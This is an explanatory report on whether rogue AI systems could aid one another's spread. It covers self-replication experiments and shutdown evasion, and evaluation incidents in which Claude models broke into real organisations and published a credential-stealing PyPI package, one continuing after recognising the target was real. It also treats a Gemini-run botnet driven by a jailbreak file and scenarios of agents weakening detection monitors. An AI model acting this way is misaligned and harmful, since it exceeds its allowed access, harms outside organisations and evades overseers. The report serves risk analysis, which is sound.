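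There appears to be no public case of one rogue system helping an unconnected one, so the evidence comes from what individual AI systems have done and from how malware has behaved in similar situations. A rogue system could help another by leaving the machines it has compromised accessible, by buying services that both use, by adding to information that any system can read, or by keeping defenders too busy to deal with both.

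### How a rogue system might survive

METR published its "rogue replication" threat model in November 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a class of threat in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the likely result as a population of copies that keeps running after its owner's task has ended. The owner could do little to stop them, because nobody has the authority to shut down copies spread across many other people's machines.

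*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states that, to survive, a system must make copies faster than defenders take them down. This is close to the earlier rule that a program spreads if R is above 1. If each copy makes a new one every five days and lasts ten days, it makes two before it disappears, so R is 2.

AI developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules since 2024. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger. A later version made it only a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for that level of safeguards. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

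Over the same period, models became much better at it. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to break into a server and install a working AI model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Claude had no access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a model, so it installed a version of Qwen, which anyone can download. A smaller Qwen model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of runs. In another test, it spread from a server in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

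The success rates would probably be much lower on the open internet. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the model where to find it. Each target also needed powerful graphics processors to run the copy, and few servers on the internet have them. Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports similar strengths and weaknesses in a worm controlled by an AI model and tested on an isolated network. The worm's individual attacks were fragile, but other copies could keep trying difficult targets until an attack succeeded.

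In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that AI systems had shown an ability to persist only in certain laboratory settings. For example, they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. By October, AI systems had broken out of test environments and into real organisations, but *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical.

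METR has since examined whether rogue agents could survive inside the companies that build them, where they would not need to find or rent computers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

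### The package that ran on 15 machines

In July 2026 Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were looking for a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests.

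In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions telling employees to install a software package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated security systems removed it. One of those 15 systems was a scanner at a security company. The package sent the company's login details to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude used those details to get further into the company's systems.

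Anyone who had those login details could have used them until the company changed them, even after the package was removed, just as a stolen password still works after StealC is deleted. But Anthropic does not say whether outsiders could reach the collection point, or whether the package left a back door on any of the 15 systems. Nothing in its account suggests that another attacker benefited.

In the other two incidents, the models entered through weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords and pages that required no login. Other attackers could have used the same weaknesses without Claude's involvement, so the intrusions did not necessarily help them.

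The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. Access left by an AI system could therefore last long enough for someone else to find it. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes an agent in a simulated company that switched off a machine's protection during a routine task, and malware then got in.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. They were rogue only in that nobody had authorised them to attack real organisations. One of them, an unreleased research model, stopped when it identified its target as real, while the older Opus 4.7 continued.

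An AI system might be able to use leftover access more flexibly than a worm can. Nimda could use Code Red II's back door only because its author knew about it and wrote code for it. In Air and colleagues' tests, the models worked out for themselves what was wrong with each server and how to get in. A system with that ability might be able to use an opening its developers had never heard of.

### An agent that runs on other people's models

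A hacked server running an AI model would be especially useful to leave behind. Criminals already look for AI models left open to the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent that uses such models for its reasoning, so their owners pay for the computation. Symantec captured the agent's instructions in the summer of 2026 with a honeypot that posed as an unprotected AI service. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval and included tools for stealing passwords, mining cryptocurrency and reinfecting machines.

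The agent also looked for leaked access keys and more open models. In TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, Symantec explains that the design lets each compromise provide resources for the next one. But the honeypot did not run the agent's tools, and Symantec did not report how many victims the agent had.

People built this agent to commit crimes, so it was apparently doing what its operators wanted, although TechRadar calls it "rogue". It still shows how one system could benefit from what another leaves behind. If a rogue system installed a model on a hacked server and left it open to requests, an agent like this could use the model without identifying who installed it.

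### Paying for the same services

A rogue system that rented a server from a bulletproof host would help keep the host in business, and another rogue system could then rent from it. But one customer would make little difference. In the earlier example of a host with fixed costs of $10,000 a month, a 101st customer lowers everyone's price by about a dollar. AI systems would have to become a large part of a host's business before their payments could keep it open for others.

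They would also need money. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account for its PyPI registration. It tried several ways to get the money for one and failed, then found a free email provider that did not require a phone number. This is a single case, but it suggests that having to pay can stop a system that is otherwise capable of a serious attack, and that a system can sometimes manage without paying.

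Criminals might be reluctant to deal with a customer they can't identify, especially one that could be a police trap, but criminal markets such as MaxiDed worked with very little trust, and a host that takes payment in advance has little to lose. The AI system would take the greater risk, because it could pay a dishonest host and get nothing.

Some developers want AI systems to support themselves. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control* (in Romanian) describes Conway, a platform launched in February 2026 whose developers claimed to have created an AI that could pay for its own existence and reproduce without human help. The article summarises a report by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who notes that agents' abilities were still limited at the time.

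### One man's botnet, run by Gemini

A human criminal can supply the money and accounts that an AI system lacks. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* is based on 200 session logs from a lone criminal known as bandcampro. Between March 19 and April 21, 2026, he used Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to control eight infected computers at a dental clinic. He typed requests in Russian, and Gemini wrote the code, sent the commands and fixed most of the problems.

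When security products began to block his old command-and-control server, he told Gemini to study a guide to moving the botnet. Six minutes later a new server was running. Regaining control of all the infected computers took two hours and 40 minutes from when he began, partly because he took a break. Gemini found that some of their traffic was still going to the old server and told him to shut it down.

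Gemini produced 89% of the text in the logs and made 59 suggestions he had not asked for, but he still chose the targets and the aims. Gemini refused when he asked for a program that would spread by itself across a network. When he could not get around a refusal, he moved on to something else.

The case is therefore poor evidence of what a rogue system would do by itself, but it is good evidence that an AI model can run a small botnet. It also shows an AI model using data that other criminals had stolen. Bandcampro had Gemini process data from password stealers and guess people's current passwords from old ones in a database of stolen logins, and a few of the guesses worked. Neither he nor Gemini needed any contact with the thieves.

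### Information that any system can read

The instructions for running bandcampro's botnet fit in three text files totaling about five kilobytes. One got Gemini to ignore its safety rules, and the other two explained how to run the botnet and rebuild it on a new server. Trend Micro expects this method to spread because criminals can post such files on a forum, and any capable coding agent could follow them. Trend Micro does not report anyone else using bandcampro's files.

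A text file keeps working after somebody cleans a particular machine, unlike a back door. It also does not have to match the reader's software, so a note written by one AI model may make sense to a model from another developer. A program written for Mydoom's back door was useful only on machines that had that back door.

AI systems have already used public repositories to copy themselves. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the agent downloaded the Qwen model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the machine it was on. Nobody had suggested this. But Qwen's developers had put the model there, so this doesn't show one rogue system helping another.

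During the July attack, OpenAI's agents came closer to helping other systems without coordinating with them. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI said some of the agents copied private test data into a public dataset. An unrelated system could have read the data there, but it would have helped only a system facing the same test.

Public information also helps defenders. Investigators can learn what to look for by reading the same file an agent uses to learn how to run a botnet, and a website's operators can delete a page or block the agents that write on it. Agents are most likely to help one another through a public store of information when nobody responsible is watching it, as on the nearly abandoned German wiki.

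### Several incidents at once

Two rogue systems could help each other even if they ran on different kinds of machines, as long as the same defenders had to deal with both. Suppose defenders can shut down 100 copies a day, and each system makes 60. The defenders can keep up with either system alone, but together the systems make 120 copies a day, so the total grows by 20 a day.

Defenders often take much longer to notice an attack than an AI system needs to make a copy. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in tests by Air and colleagues, who cite a typical detection time of 10 days from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. OpenAI noticed its agents' unusual activity on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. These delays would help any intruder, but they are not evidence that one incident distracted defenders from another.

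November 2026 was a busy month for security teams. According to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, an opinion newsletter, US agencies told organisations to fix two critical flaws in PHP immediately or take affected systems offline. On November 13 the FBI warned that criminals were using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool, to automate break-ins. The newsletter gives no example of an attack that succeeded because defenders were occupied with something else. Major technology outages that month led to speculation about AI, but IBTimes UK reports that officials and the companies involved had no evidence of malicious activity.

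The July incidents suggest the opposite. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it found three incidents of its own the day after starting. Without OpenAI's disclosure, those intrusions might have gone unnoticed for longer. Automatic defences also do not become overworked the way people do. For example, PyPI removed Claude's package without waiting for anyone to investigate.

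Overstretching defenders would probably matter most for work that only people can do, such as finding out how an intruder got in or persuading a server's owner to clean it. Nobody appears to have measured how many incidents of this kind would cause defenders to start falling behind.

### When the earlier intruder gets in the way

An AI system that needs a server's graphics processors has the same reason to remove rivals as a cryptocurrency-mining program does. The larger Qwen model in Air and colleagues' tests needed two expensive processors and about 119 gigabytes of storage. If one rogue system were already using a server's processors, another would have to remove it, settle for a smaller model or find another server. The first system might also close the opening it had used to get in, as Mirai did.

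Rivalry should matter less when a system runs its model on a different machine from the ones it attacks. Symantec's agent could run a model on one machine and attack victims on others. On those machines it might need only a password, which another system could also copy.

The earlier intruder may also alert the owner. In the first section's example, a program with a = 0.8 on clean machines and b = 8 on compromised ones had an R of 1.16 when 5% of machines were compromised. If defenders clean 80% of those compromised machines and close the openings before the later system arrives, it can still use the remaining 1% of all machines but gets nothing from the other 4%.

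R = 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 8 = 0.76 + 0.08 = 0.84

The spread fails. In this example, defenders need to clean and close just over 40% of the compromised machines to bring R below 1.

| Share of compromised machines cleaned and closed | R for the later system |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.16 |
| 40% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.76 |

Above 90%, R falls below the 0.8 it would have on untouched machines, so the later system does worse than if the earlier one had never existed. This happens because the earlier system has caused owners to fix more weaknesses than it left open.

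How well this works depends largely on speed. The package on PyPI lasted about an hour, but two of the organisations that Claude had entered did not know about the intrusion until Anthropic told them. A system that arrived in the meantime would have found everything still open. Defenders may also remove malware from a machine without fixing the flaw that let it in, as the FBI did with the hacked Exchange servers. If the 4% only became ordinary machines again, R would be about 0.87, still too low for the program to spread.

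All these values are invented, and nobody appears to have measured a, b or c for AI systems. Air and colleagues' success rates are not enough to calculate a, because nobody knows how many vulnerable servers a copy could find on the internet before someone shut it down. At a 33% success rate, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B would need to attack only three servers like those in the tests to make one new copy on average. To estimate b, researchers could run the same tests on otherwise identical servers, some of which another AI system had already compromised. To estimate c, they would need to know how many machines rogue systems had compromised, including those whose owners had not noticed.

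### Disagreement about the danger

The Hugging Face attack alarmed Ajeya Cotra, one of its investigators. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers had known about six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company, which could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it.

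Cotra's scenario depends on deliberate cooperation, and agents that could use an AI company's computers would have little need for what other systems left behind. But if they weakened the company's monitoring to protect themselves, an unrelated rogue agent there would also be harder to detect.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", according to IBTimes UK. Such a botnet could leave openings for every other rogue system, or shut them all out if it removed rivals as Mirai did.

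According to Digi24, Hayum's CNAS report distinguishes the agents that attacked real organisations in 2026 from "sovereign agents", which would get their own computing power, copy themselves and resist shutdown. Hayum describes a possible future in which a varied population of sovereign agents becomes a permanent part of society, and argues that the United States should prepare in case prevention fails.

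Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, also expects many rogue systems but is less worried about them. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI*, a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes him as saying he would not be very surprised if some already existed. He thought they were probably not very good at what they did and would not last long without substantial human support. He expected there to be many in a few years, and called relying only on containment or alignment to prevent this "a kind of wishful thinking".

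Achiam guessed that the outcome would be much less catastrophic than people predict, because loss of control is a matter of degree and it is unclear how rogue systems could coerce anyone. The blog's author disagreed, arguing that such systems could interfere with the software behind banks, power grids and air traffic control.

Achiam's forecast matters even if he is right about the danger. A few short-lived systems would leave little for others to find, but if many survived, c might become high enough for a later system to spread.
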